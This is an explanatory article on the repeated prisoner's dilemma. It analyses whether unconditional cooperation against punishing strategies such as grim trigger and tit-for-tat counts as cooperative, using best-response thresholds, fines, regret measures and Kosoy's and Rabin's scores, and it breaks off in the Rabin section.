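# Does always cooperating count as cooperative when the other player punishes defection?

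## The game, the strategies and the question

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it as a simple model of cases where individual interest and joint benefit conflict. In the repeated version, the same two players meet round after round and remember what happened, so either can answer a defection by defecting later. Someone who cooperates in every round may be generous, or may have noticed that the other player would punish any defection enough to make it unprofitable. An observer would see the same moves in both cases, so whether to call the player cooperative depends on what one means by the word.

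### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two robbery suspects held in separate cells. A prosecutor offers them both the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both serve a token sentence on a lesser charge. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the accomplice, not the prosecutor) and confessing "defecting". Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried a game of this kind on two colleagues in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

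The table below uses points instead of prison terms. In each cell, the first number is the score of the player whose cooperativeness is in question, and the second is the co-player's.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have customary letters: T = 5, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better move whatever the other player does. But two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

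Repeated play usually requires one more condition, that R is at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so the players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the payoffs in such a game can represent any goals the players have, not just self-interest. Here, the points represent only what each player gets for itself. If they also included a player's concern for the other, we couldn't tell from them whether that player had given anything up for the other's sake.

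### Many rounds

Suppose two players know that they will meet exactly a hundred times. In the last round, neither can be punished later, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 99 will affect round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The argument assumes a lot about what the players know of each other's rationality, and real people in long games mostly don't behave like this until near the end. But it does show that the threat of punishment works only when there is no known last round.

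The usual remedy is to leave the length of the game uncertain. After every round, there is a fixed chance δ (delta) that another round follows. All the examples here use δ = 0.9, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds on average, and the players never know in advance which round will be the last. The arithmetic is the same if δ is read as a discount, so that a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now.

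A player's total is then its payoff in the first round, plus δ times its payoff in the second, plus δ² times its payoff in the third, and so on. Mutual cooperation forever gives 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Multiplying this total by (1 − δ) turns it back into 3, which is easier to compare with the numbers in the table. The result is the payoff per round, an average in which early rounds weigh more than late ones. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses the same measure and the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

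### Four strategies

In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan that assigns a move, or a probability of each move, to every history the players could have produced so far. One round has four possible outcomes, so there are 16 possible histories after two rounds and 1,024 after five. An actual match follows only one sequence of moves, called the path of play. The rest of a player's strategy specifies the moves they would have made in situations that never came up.

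Four strategies are enough for most of what follows.

- Always-cooperate, or AllC, cooperates in every round whatever the co-player does.
- Always-defect, or AllD, defects in every round.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the co-player defects once, and from then on defects for ever.

Tit-for-tat became famous as Anatol Rapoport's winning entry in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. John Nash had described grim trigger in the early 1950s, in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.

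Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both punish a player who defects by defecting afterwards, but they differ in how long they do so. Suppose a player cooperates twice, defects in round three, and then goes back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat defects in round four and cooperates again from round five. Grim trigger defects in round four and in every round after that. AllC cooperates in every round.

Now let a player use AllC against each of the four for five rounds, writing C for cooperate and D for defect.

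| Co-player's strategy | Player's moves (AllC) | Co-player's moves | Player's points | Co-player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | C C C C C | C C C C C | 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 |
| AllD | C C C C C | D D D D D | 0 0 0 0 0 | 5 5 5 5 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C C | C C C C C | 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 |
| Grim trigger | C C C C C | C C C C C | 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 |

Three of the four rows are the same, and they would still be the same after five hundred rounds. AllC never defects, so tit-for-tat and grim trigger never punish it. All three strategies are what Axelrod called "nice", meaning that they are never the first to defect, so any pairing of them produces unbroken mutual cooperation. Neither the players nor an outside observer can tell the strategies apart by watching them cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player using tit-for-tat has no way of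 telling one nice strategy from another.

### The same record, different incentives

In both the first and last rows, the player and co-player each cooperate five times and score 15 points. What would have happened if the player had defected every time instead?

If the player had always defected, it would have earned 5 per round against AllC, for a total of 25 over the five rounds. Against grim trigger it would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 9. Over the whole game at δ = 0.9, permanent defection is worth 5 per round against AllC and 1.4 per round against grim trigger, while cooperation is worth 3 against either. (*Repeated Games* gives the general value against grim trigger as 5 − 4δ.) So the player gave up 2 points per round by cooperating with AllC, but would have lost more than half its payoff by defecting against grim trigger. An observer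 could not learn this from the moves, because the difference lies entirely in how the co-player would have responded to defection.

Game theorists call a strategy a best response to a co-player's strategy if no other strategy would earn the player more against it. AllC is a best response to grim trigger when δ is high enough, as 0.9 is, but not to another AllC, against which AllD earns more. A best response needn't be unique. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger itself earn the same 3 per round against grim trigger as AllC does, because all three lead to the same moves.

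The parts of a strategy that are never used can be quite strange. *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives an example which, in the terms used here, has a co-player who always defects and a player who plans to defect until the co-player has cooperated ten times, then cooperate forever. The plan is a best response because the co-player never cooperates. The promise of later cooperation could be read as generous, but the player never has to keep it. Grim trigger against AllC is the reverse case, where the part the player never has to carry out is harsh.

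A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player could gain by changing alone. Some care is needed here, because the match between AllC and grim trigger isn't one. The player using AllC is doing as well as it can. The player using grim trigger is not: it earns 3 a round from someone it could exploit for 5. Two players who both use grim trigger, on the other hand, are in equilibrium at δ = 0.9. Put the three matches side by side:

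| Match | Moves | Who is playing a best response |
|---|---|---|
| AllC and AllC | C every round, both players | Neither |
| AllC and grim trigger | C every round, both players | Only the AllC player |
| Grim trigger and grim trigger | C every round, both players | Both |

In equilibrium, neither player has a payoff reason to change strategy, given what the other is doing. Equilibrium is not a mark of cooperation, or of good conduct in general, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, for any value of δ. Friedman and Oprea (2012) note in *A Continuous Dilemma* that patient players can sustain cooperation by means such as grim trigger, but can just as easily sustain permanent defection and many other wasteful patterns.

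### What "cooperative" describes

People apply the word "cooperative" to at least four different things, and much of the disagreement about the AllC player comes from switching between them.

In the narrowest sense, to cooperate is to choose the option that the modeller has labelled C in a given round. The label depends on the option's place in the payoff table, not on why a player chose it. In the story of the cells, C means keeping quiet about a robbery. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means giving away a cap in the hope of getting one in a colour you prefer. The two construction firms in *Repeated Games* "cooperate" when they both bid high for municipal contracts, at the expense of the city that pays for the schools and roads. The label "defect" doesn't reveal a player's character either. A player may defect out of greed or in response to someone else's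 greed, and grim trigger defects only for the second reason.

Even within one game, the label "cooperation" can cover rather different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when the players move in turn instead of at once, we tend to see the first player's choice of C as generous, or perhaps calculated, and the second player's choice of C as fair.

An outcome is cooperative when both players choose C and each gets 3, so it depends on both players. Against AllD, an AllC player cooperates in every round but never reaches a cooperative outcome, and it would be odd to blame the AllC player for that. By the same reasoning, an AllC player can't take sole credit for getting 3 in every round against grim trigger, because grim trigger also had to cooperate.

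A strategy can be cooperative too, and judging whether it is means considering what it would do in situations that may never arise. AllC and grim trigger make the same moves against any nice co-player, but after a defection AllC would keep cooperating and grim trigger would never cooperate again. Which strategy is more cooperative is open to argument. AllC is more generous, but grim trigger gives the co-player a reason to cooperate, which AllC does not, and many people would regard a willingness to answer defection as part of being a good partner.

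Besides the strategy, there is the agent, whoever or whatever picked it. Suppose Ada and Ben each play a match against grim trigger, and both know it. Ada cooperates with everybody. Before each match, Ben works out which strategy will get him the highest payoff against that co-player. Against grim trigger, he finds that AllC does as well as any other strategy, so he uses it. Ada and Ben make the same moves and get the same outcomes. Their strategies for this match are also the same, including what they would do after histories that never occur. But against an AllC player, Ben would defect in every round, while Ada would still cooperate. The rule Ben uses to choose his strategies isn't part of any one of them, so even a complete description of his strategy against grim trigger would not distinguish him from Ada.

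Ben knows his co-player's strategy, but a real player may not. Since AllC and grim trigger behave alike until somebody defects, a player may cooperate for a hundred rounds for fear of punishment when its co-player would have cooperated no matter what. Defecting would have scored higher in that match, so cooperating was not a best response to the co-player's actual strategy. It wasn't generous either, because the player cooperated only to avoid a punishment that would never have come.

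## Work out whether cooperation is the best response

To know whether a player gave anything up by cooperating, we need to know what the best alternative would have earned. That depends on the payoffs, δ, and how the co-player would have responded to a defection. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat respond differently, and cooperation is the best response to each under different conditions.

### Against grim trigger

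If the player defects in the first round, it earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Grim trigger then defects forever, and the player can do no better than defect as well, so it earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Discounted to the first round, those losses of 2 per round total 2δ/(1 − δ), which is 18 at δ = 0.9.

In payoff per round, AllC earns 3 and permanent defection earns 5 − 4δ. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2. In letters:

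δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Waiting doesn't help the defector, because cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth brings the same gain and the same losses, only later. Going back to cooperation after defecting is worse than continuing to defect, because it earns 0 a round instead of 1. There are no other plans to check, so AllC is a best response to grim trigger whenever δ is at least 1/2. *Repeated Games* gives an example on each side of this threshold, with permanent defection against grim trigger earning 4 a round at δ = 1/4 and only 2 at δ = 3/4.

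*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) states the condition more compactly by rescaling the payoffs so that T is 1 and P is 0. If r is the rescaled reward, the condition is r + δ ≥ 1. For the payoffs used here, r is 1/2. The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear because a player who defects against grim trigger and keeps defecting never receives it.

### Against tit-for-tat

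Permanent defection earns the same 5 − 4δ against tit-for-tat. But tit-for-tat cooperates again after the player cooperates, so the player can also alternate between defecting and cooperating while the co-player retaliates, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, rules out this alternation for players who don't discount the future. With the payoffs used here it averages 2.5 a round, less than 3. With discounting, the 5 counts for more because it comes first. The total is 5 + 5δ² + 5δ⁴ + … = 5/(1 − δ²), and multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 5/(1 + δ) per round. Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5/(1 + δ), so δ must be at least 2/3. In letters:

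δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

This time S matters, because the player has to sit through a round of being exploited to get back into favour.

| Player's plan | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, against either punisher | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always defect, against either punisher | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Alternate, against tit-for-tat | 3.57 | 3.13 | 2.63 |

In the middle column, where δ = 0.6, AllC is a best response to grim trigger but not to tit-for-tat. Anyone who compared AllC only with permanent defection would miss this.

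No other plan beats the best of these three. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last one, so the player is always in one of two situations, with the co-player about to either cooperate or defect. Some plan that always makes the same choice in the same situation will do at least as well as any other. There are four such plans. Two of them never defect first, so they earn 3, and the other two are permanent defection and alternation. AllC is therefore a best response to tit-for-tat when δ is at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here.

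Both thresholds are low. A game lasts two rounds on average when δ is 1/2, and three when δ is 2/3. When δ is below 1/2, cooperation is not the best response to either punisher.

### Other strategies do just as well

In a game without mistakes, AllC is never the only best response. For example, another strategy could cooperate until it has itself defected once, and then always defect. Without mistakes, it never defects, so it makes the same moves as AllC against every co-player and earns the same payoff.

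Against a punisher that never defects first, many more strategies tie. Rasmusen cites a count of over two billion strategies for a five-round prisoner's dilemma. The exact number is 2³¹, because a strategy chooses one of two moves for each of the 31 possible sequences of co-player moves so far. If the co-player always cooperates, only five of those 31 choices are used. About 67 million strategies (2²⁶) cooperate in all five and so produce the same perfect record, though some would answer a defection by defecting for the rest of the game and others would ignore it.

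So when we find that cooperation is a best response, we learn about the player's moves but very little about the rest of its strategy. Above the threshold of δ = 1/2, the best responses to grim trigger are exactly the strategies that keep cooperating with it. At the threshold, AllD is also a best response, since it also earns 3.

### The punisher could do better

Neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger is a best response to AllC, because both keep cooperating with it when defecting would give a higher payoff, so neither is in Nash equilibrium with AllC at any δ. If we went by payoffs alone, the punisher would be the player giving up a gain in this match.

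Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. They cooperate in every round, just as an AllC player and a tit-for-tat player do together, but both would lose by defecting. A player who switches from tit-for-tat to AllC earns the same and removes the co-player's reason to cooperate.

It also matters whether the punisher would want to punish. Rasmusen points out that two tit-for-tat players fall into alternating retaliation after one defection, so the injured player would do better to let the first offence go. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if each player's strategy is still a best response after every possible history, including the ones that never occur. A pair of grim triggers passes this test at δ = 0.9, but a pair of tit-for-tats fails it. A tit-for-tat player facing AllC has no such reason to hold back, because defecting on someone who will go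 on cooperating earns 5 instead of 3. The AllC player's unconditional cooperation therefore makes the threat of punishment believable.

### When there is a last round

If both players know which round is the last, AllC isn't a best response to any strategy, because a defection in that round goes unpunished. Over ten undiscounted rounds against grim trigger, AllC earns 30 points, only 2 fewer than the 32 from cooperating nine times and then defecting.

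The ending can have this effect even if the players don't know exactly when it will come. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that will end at some unknown time before a fixed date from a game with a constant chance of ending. In the first, the time left shrinks towards zero, so players can still reason backward from the last round. With a constant chance of ending, the expected time left is the same after a thousand rounds as it was at the start.

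Not everyone accepts that a last round should rule out cooperation in earlier ones. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses its own equilibrium concept, in which a player follows grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game. Becoming more likely to defect in the last round therefore means becoming more likely to defect in every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is then an equilibrium in any game of three rounds or more. In a three-round game, defecting first gains 2 in any round, but costs 4 in later punishment if it happens in round one, 2 in round two and nothing in round three. When such defections are rare, they are about equally likely in each round, and the gains and losses both add up to 6, leaving no net gain. This may not be the right way to model a player, though. A player who can count the rounds can surely treat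 the last one differently, and for that player the usual result still holds.

### When punishment comes late or not at all

Grim trigger reacts to defection immediately, but many real punishers don't. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a version that reacts one round late. The delay raises the threshold for δ from (T − R)/(T − P) to its square root, about 0.71 with these payoffs. More generally, if the player can defect for n rounds before a lasting punishment begins, defecting throughout earns 5 − 4δⁿ per round, so cooperation is a best response only if δⁿ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, defecting throughout earns more than cooperating if the player gets seven or more unpunished rounds.

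Now suppose that the co-player notices each defection only with probability q, and can't infer the ones it misses from its own payoffs. Against grim trigger, a defection gains 2 and risks a loss worth 18, so cooperation is a best response when 18q ≥ 2, meaning the co-player notices at least one defection in nine. Tit-for-tat takes away only 3 points, one round later, which are worth 2.7 now, so a co-player using it must notice at least 74% of defections. If the co-player notices none of them, the player can take 5 in every round, and AllC earns 2 less per round than defecting, just as it does against another AllC player.

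A player may also be unsure what kind of co-player it has. According to *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), most people in experiments choose one of three strategies: grim trigger, AllD or tit-for-tat. In a simpler case, the co-player is either grim trigger or AllC. Permanent defection earns 1.4 against grim trigger and 5 against AllC, while cooperation earns 3 against both. Cooperation is therefore the better bet if the chance of grim trigger is above 5/9. So a self-interested player that cooperates because it mistakenly fears punishment may still have chosen well, given what it knew.

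### When players make mistakes

So far every player has carried out its strategy perfectly. Now suppose an AllC player defects once by accident and then goes back to cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the player gains 2 and then loses 3 before cooperation resumes. Against grim trigger, the co-player defects in every later round, so the AllC player earns 0 in each of them.

Defecting would now earn the AllC player 1 a round, so AllC is no longer a best response to grim trigger. A player who understands its situation and still cooperates can't be doing so for the payoff. The rounds after a mistake are therefore much more informative about why a player cooperates than the hundreds before it.

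Against tit-for-tat, by contrast, a player who defects by accident does best to accept the retaliation and carry on cooperating, as AllC does. Grim trigger would instead defect for ever, and tit-for-tat would start alternating between cooperation and defection. If either player may slip at any time, but rarely, these strategies no longer tie with AllC. At δ = 0.9, AllC becomes the single best response to tit-for-tat, so a selfish player would choose it even though it is the most forgiving of the four strategies.

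After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating for each other's last retaliation. Rand, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2009), in *Direct reciprocity with costly punishment*, compare them with two generous tit-for-tat players, who always answer cooperation with cooperation but forgive some defections, for example one in three. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players average only (R + P + T + S)/4, or 2.25 here, while two generous ones average close to 3.

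For the player, however, a forgiven defection is no different from an unnoticed one. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat must punish at least 74% of defections to deter them, so it can forgive at most 26%. That limit rises to one in three as δ approaches 1. If the co-player forgives more than the limit, a player who keeps cooperating gives up points.

### Fines

All the punishments so far consist of withholding cooperation, so they work only if there are later rounds. A fine can work in a single round. If anyone who defects loses f points, whatever the other player does, then against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 − f and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 − f and cooperating earns 0. Cooperating is better in both cases when f is greater than both T − R, which is 2, and P − S, which is 1, so the fine must be more than 2.

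With a smaller fine of f = 1.5, defecting against a cooperator still gives a higher payoff than cooperating (3.5 rather than 3), but defecting against a defector gives a lower one (−0.5 rather than 0). So each player's best response is the opposite of the other's move.

The two conditions are the same in the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma that many papers use. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* describes cooperating in this game as paying a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. T − R and P − S then both equal c, so a fine deters defection when it is larger than c.

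With a large enough fine the player doesn't need to know anything about its co-player. Cooperating in that single round is strictly best even against someone certain to defect, so the cooperation reveals still less about the player than it did with grim trigger. (Whether such a fine amounts to coercion is a separate matter.)

Whether cooperation is the best response depends on who imposes the fine. Armao (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment*, looks at a game where only cooperators punish, each giving up α to take β from a defector. If β exceeds what a player loses by cooperating, two such cooperators are in equilibrium. But two defectors are too, since neither fines the other. With the payoffs used here, α = 1 and β = 3, cooperating and punishing beats defecting only when the chance of meeting another punisher is above two thirds. A fine from outside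 would make cooperation the best response to any opponent. Armao also reports that evolution stops favouring cooperation once defectors can punish cooperators too.

### Paying to punish in a repeated game

In a repeated game, a punisher may be able to respond to defection either by defecting in return or by giving up some of its own payoff to inflict a loss. Rand and colleagues studied a game that offers both options. In each round, a player can cooperate, giving up c so that the other gains b; defect, which may gain the player d and make the other lose e; or punish, giving up α so that the other loses β. They considered all reactive strategies, which choose among the three moves with probabilities that depend only on the other player's previous move. They looked for cooperative equilibria, in which two players with the same strategy always cooperate unless someone makes an error.

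If punishing lowers a player's own payoff more than cooperating does (α > c), the only cooperative equilibrium is generous tit-for-tat, which never uses costly punishment. If punishing lowers it less, there are infinitely many cooperative equilibria, and in some of them players respond to defection with costly punishment.

The reason lies in what a reactive co-player responds to. My move this round has an immediate cost or gain for me, and it affects the co-player's next move, and that is all it does. Its value to me is therefore the same whatever the co-player has just done. Errors mean that every part of a strategy sometimes comes into use, so if I ever punish in equilibrium, punishing must be worth as much to me as cooperating. But cooperating already brings the best possible reply, which is certain cooperation. Punishing can't bring a better one, so it can only keep up if it costs no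 more than cooperating does. (The paper's abstract has the two cases the other way round, which this argument rules out.)

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes defects, so in this equilibrium defecting must give exactly the same payoff as cooperating. AllC and AllD are therefore both best responses to such a co-player. A player who always cooperates would get the same payoff by defecting, so its payoffs are not evidence of either generosity or fear of punishment.

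When punishing takes little from the punisher, it can support cooperation even if b is less than c. Both players then lose more than they gain each round, but they continue because stopping would leave them even worse off. They are cooperating in the modeller's sense, though both would be better off if they did nothing.

Rand and colleagues also simulated how such strategies spread. In one set of runs, 50 players earned payoffs against one another, and a randomly chosen player could copy another's strategy or, occasionally, try a new one. The simulation ran for 20 million generations with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 4, once with punishers giving up very little payoff (α = 0.1) and once with them giving up a lot (α = 10). Cooperation was common in both. For every set of parameters they tried, players answered defection with defection more often than with costly punishment, even where punishing reduced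 their own payoff less. Although the equilibrium analysis found cooperative equilibria with b below c, the simulated populations did not settle into cooperation there. The successful strategies also seldom cooperated after a defection, so they were less generous than that analysis would suggest.

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand, Nowak and Fudenberg had 104 students from the Boston area play repeated games in pairs, using the same three moves. The five highest earners never used costly punishment, and those who earned least tended to use it most, according to Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008). This correlation may partly reflect bad luck, because someone paired with persistent defectors has more occasions to punish and earns less anyway.

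*When Punishment Pays* makes a more basic criticism of this line of work. Players in these studies punish instead of cooperating, whereas most other models let them do both in turn. The studies also look only at pairs, where tit-for-tat already secures cooperation and costly punishment adds little. In a larger group, defecting in return also hurts the members who cooperated, so punishing only the defector has an advantage that it lacks in a pair. This is a good reason not to generalise from pairs to groups. For two players, though, the criticism if anything supports the simulations, because the punisher that an always-cooperating player most needs to consider is one who stops cooperating.

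## Compute the scores for a single match

Once we know what a best response would earn, we can try to measure how cooperative the player was. There are several ways to do this, and they disagree about AllC. The table shows the scores for an AllC player against each of the four co-players at δ = 0.9, with all payoffs per round. We calculated these figures from the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 rather than taking them from the works that define the scores.

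| Score for the AllC player | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against tit-for-tat | Against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperative moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Joint payoff | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Forgone payoff | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgone payoff if the co-player's moves stay fixed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Co-player's payoff, from worst possible (0) to best possible (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
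| Kindness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Who could gain by lowering the joint payoff | Both | Player | Co-player | Co-player |
| Individual capability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Moves and totals

The share of cooperative moves depends only on the player's own moves, not on the payoffs, the co-player's moves or how the co-player would have responded to a defection, so it is 100% in every column. Retaliation also lowers the score. A tit-for-tat player who meets AllD cooperates only in the first round, so it scores 10% if each round is given its discounted weight. Anyone who thinks a good partner may answer defection with defection will find that too low.

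The joint payoff is the sum of what the two players earn. It is 6 when both always cooperate, which is the most this game allows, and 5 when AllC meets AllD. The AllC player makes the same moves in both matches, so the one-point drop is due to the co-player. The joint payoff also doesn't show how the points are split, which against AllD is 0 for the AllC player and 5 for the co-player.

We could instead measure how much of the joint payoff the player is responsible for. If it had always defected, the total would have been 5 against AllC, 2 against AllD and 2.3 against either punisher (1.4 for the player and 0.9 for the co-player). By always cooperating, the player therefore adds 1 against AllC, 3 against AllD and 3.7 against either punisher. Its contributions are largest against the punishers, where a selfish player would also have cooperated. Defecting against a punisher sets off a long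 run of mutual defection that lowers both players' payoffs, and this measure credits AllC with avoiding it.

### What the player gave up

Forgone payoff is what a best response would have earned minus what the player earned. For AllC, this is 2 a round against another AllC player, 0 against the two punishers, and 1 against AllD, where defecting would have earned 1 instead of 0. This score comes closest to capturing the suspicion that a player who cooperates under threat is only looking after itself.

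The score depends on the player's own payoffs and the co-player's whole strategy, but not on the co-player's payoffs. AllC gives up twice as much against AllC as against AllD, yet the co-player gains less. An AllC co-player gets 3 a round instead of the 0 it would get against a selfish player, while an AllD co-player gets 5 instead of 1.

A player can also forgo payoff without helping anyone. Against grim trigger, AllD earns 1.4 a round when it could have earned 3, so it forgoes 1.6, and its co-player earns only 0.9. A high forgone payoff can therefore indicate generosity or bad judgement.

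Researchers who study learning algorithms call this kind of quantity regret, and they have had to decide whether to include the co-player's reactions. The standard version, external regret, compares the player's payoff with what some fixed alternative would have earned against the moves the co-player actually made. By this measure, AllC also forgoes 2 a round against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, because both cooperated in every round and defecting on a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. External regret therefore makes AllC look just as generous towards grim trigger as towards another AllC player, even though grim trigger would have stopped cooperating after a defection.

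*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show the problem. Its payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are 0.6 and 0.2, which are the 3 and 1 used here divided by five. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and are in equilibrium, yet their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If both players keep their external regret low, their play averages out to mutual defection and each earns 0.2 a round.

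Liu and colleagues instead propose repeated policy regret, which accounts for how the co-player would have responded to the alternative strategy in a real match. By this measure, the regret of two tit-for-tat players grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so their average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. Forgone payoff is the same idea with discounting. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) defines a similar quantity, adaptive regret, by comparing the player's average payoff with that of the best strategy it could have followed from the start of the game. The starting point matters against grim trigger, which never forgives an earlier defection.

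These ways of counting can conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) constructs a case in which any sequence of moves that keeps external regret low does badly once reactions count, and the other way round. Grim trigger provides a simpler example:

- AllC forgoes 0 a round against grim trigger if we include reactions, and 2 if we don't.
- AllD forgoes 1.6 if we include reactions, and 0 if we don't, because defecting is the best reply to every move that grim trigger actually made.

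*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* also shows that players who use sufficiently stable learning algorithms can do well on both counts. But Liu and colleagues point out that this result assumes co-players whose strategies hardly depend on recent moves. Tit-for-tat depends only on the most recent move, so the result doesn't apply to the punishers here.

Whichever version we use, we judge the player with hindsight. Some of what it forgoes may be due to not knowing whether it is facing AllC or grim trigger.

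### What the co-player received

Forgone payoff measures the cost to the player. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a coefficient that measures the benefit to the co-player, in answer to a question that the researcher Alex Turner posted online in June 2021 about how to quantify the alignment between two players. Hold the co-player's strategy fixed and consider every strategy the player could have used against it. The coefficient is then

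(co-player's payoff − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

where "possible" means possible for the player to bring about. A score of 1 means that the player could not have done more for the co-player, and 0 means that it could not have done less.

An AllC co-player can get from 0 to 3, depending on what the player does. An AllD co-player can get from 1 to 5, and a tit-for-tat co-player from 0.9 to 3. Each gets its maximum when the player is AllC, so AllC scores 1 against all three. Provoking tit-for-tat would not raise its payoff, because tit-for-tat loses 3 when the player defects and gains only 2 when it retaliates against a player who has gone back to cooperating.

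Grim trigger never stops retaliating, and that changes the calculation. Suppose the player defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. Grim trigger gets 0 in the first round and 5 in every later round, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 per round. The player can't give it more than that. The least the player can give it comes from always defecting, which leaves grim trigger with 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 0.9 per round. AllC gives it 3, so the coefficient is

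(3 − 0.9) / (4.5 − 0.9) = 2.1 / 3.6 ≈ 0.58

AllC scores 0.58 only because grim trigger would do better if the player defected once and then cooperated in every later round, letting grim trigger exploit it. The threat of punishment doesn't itself lower the score, since tit-for-tat also punishes defection and AllC scores 1 against it. The score also depends on δ, which reflects how long the game is likely to last. When δ is 0.6 or less, grim trigger's gains in later rounds are too small to make up for its loss in the first, so AllC does as much for grim trigger as any strategy could and scores 1. As δ approaches 1, the score falls towards 1/2.

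The number correctly measures what the player did for the co-player's payoff, since grim trigger would have earned 1.5 more a round against the strategy with the perfect score. But that strategy is an odd model of cooperation. It starts with a defection, cuts the player's payoff from 3 a round to 0.5, and lowers the joint payoff from 6 to 5. Even a player who cared about the co-player's points as much as its own would refuse to give up 2.5 so that the co-player could gain 1.5. To accept, it would have to value the co-player's points at more than 1.67 times its own.

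One fix would be to calculate the most the player could have given without counting any strategy that lowers the joint payoff. The maximum against grim trigger would then be 3, and AllC would score 1. But this requires adding the two players' payoffs together. Kosoy's version never does this, so its result doesn't depend on the scale used for each player's payoffs. I'm therefore reluctant to call the original formula mistaken, but a score of 0.58 shouldn't count against the AllC player either.

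The coefficient leaves out the player's own payoffs. AllC scores 1 against AllC, where cooperating lowers its payoff by 2 a round, and also scores 1 against tit-for-tat, where cooperating doesn't lower its payoff. Turner considered this a strength. Another participant in the same discussion objected that the coefficient measures the wrong kind of thing. An outcome can be favourable or unfavourable to someone, but only agents or incentives can be aligned with them. When we call an agent aligned with us, we mean that it tends to act in ways that suit us across many situations, and one choice in one match can't establish that.

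The objector also suggested accounting for incentives by computing the coefficient for whichever strategy gives the player the highest payoff. That coefficient is 0 against AllC and AllD, because a selfish player would leave them with as little as possible, and 1 and 0.58 against the two punishers. These scores describe the incentives each co-player creates, whoever the player is. AllC also scores 1 and 0.58 against the punishers, giving them exactly what a selfish player would, but it scores 1 against both AllC and AllD. It therefore does more for its co-player than its incentives require only against AllC and AllD.

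Others in the discussion thought that the payoff table alone determines how aligned two players are, for instance through the correlation between their payoffs. If we count the four outcomes of a single round equally, that correlation is about −0.69. It doesn't depend on how the players behave, so it can describe the game but can't help us judge a player.

Kosoy's coefficient resembles an earlier measure of kindness from Rabin (1993), *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. Rabin compares the payoff a player gives the other player with an "equitable payoff", which is based on the pairs of payoffs the player could bring about, given what it believes the other will do. A pair is efficient if neither player could get more without the other getting less. The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least that the other player gets in the efficient pairs. Kindness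 is the payoff the player gives minus the equitable payoff, divided by the difference between the most and the least that the other player could get in all the pairs, efficient or not.

Treating whole strategies as the choices, and assuming that the player knows its co-player's strategy, the results for AllC are as follows.

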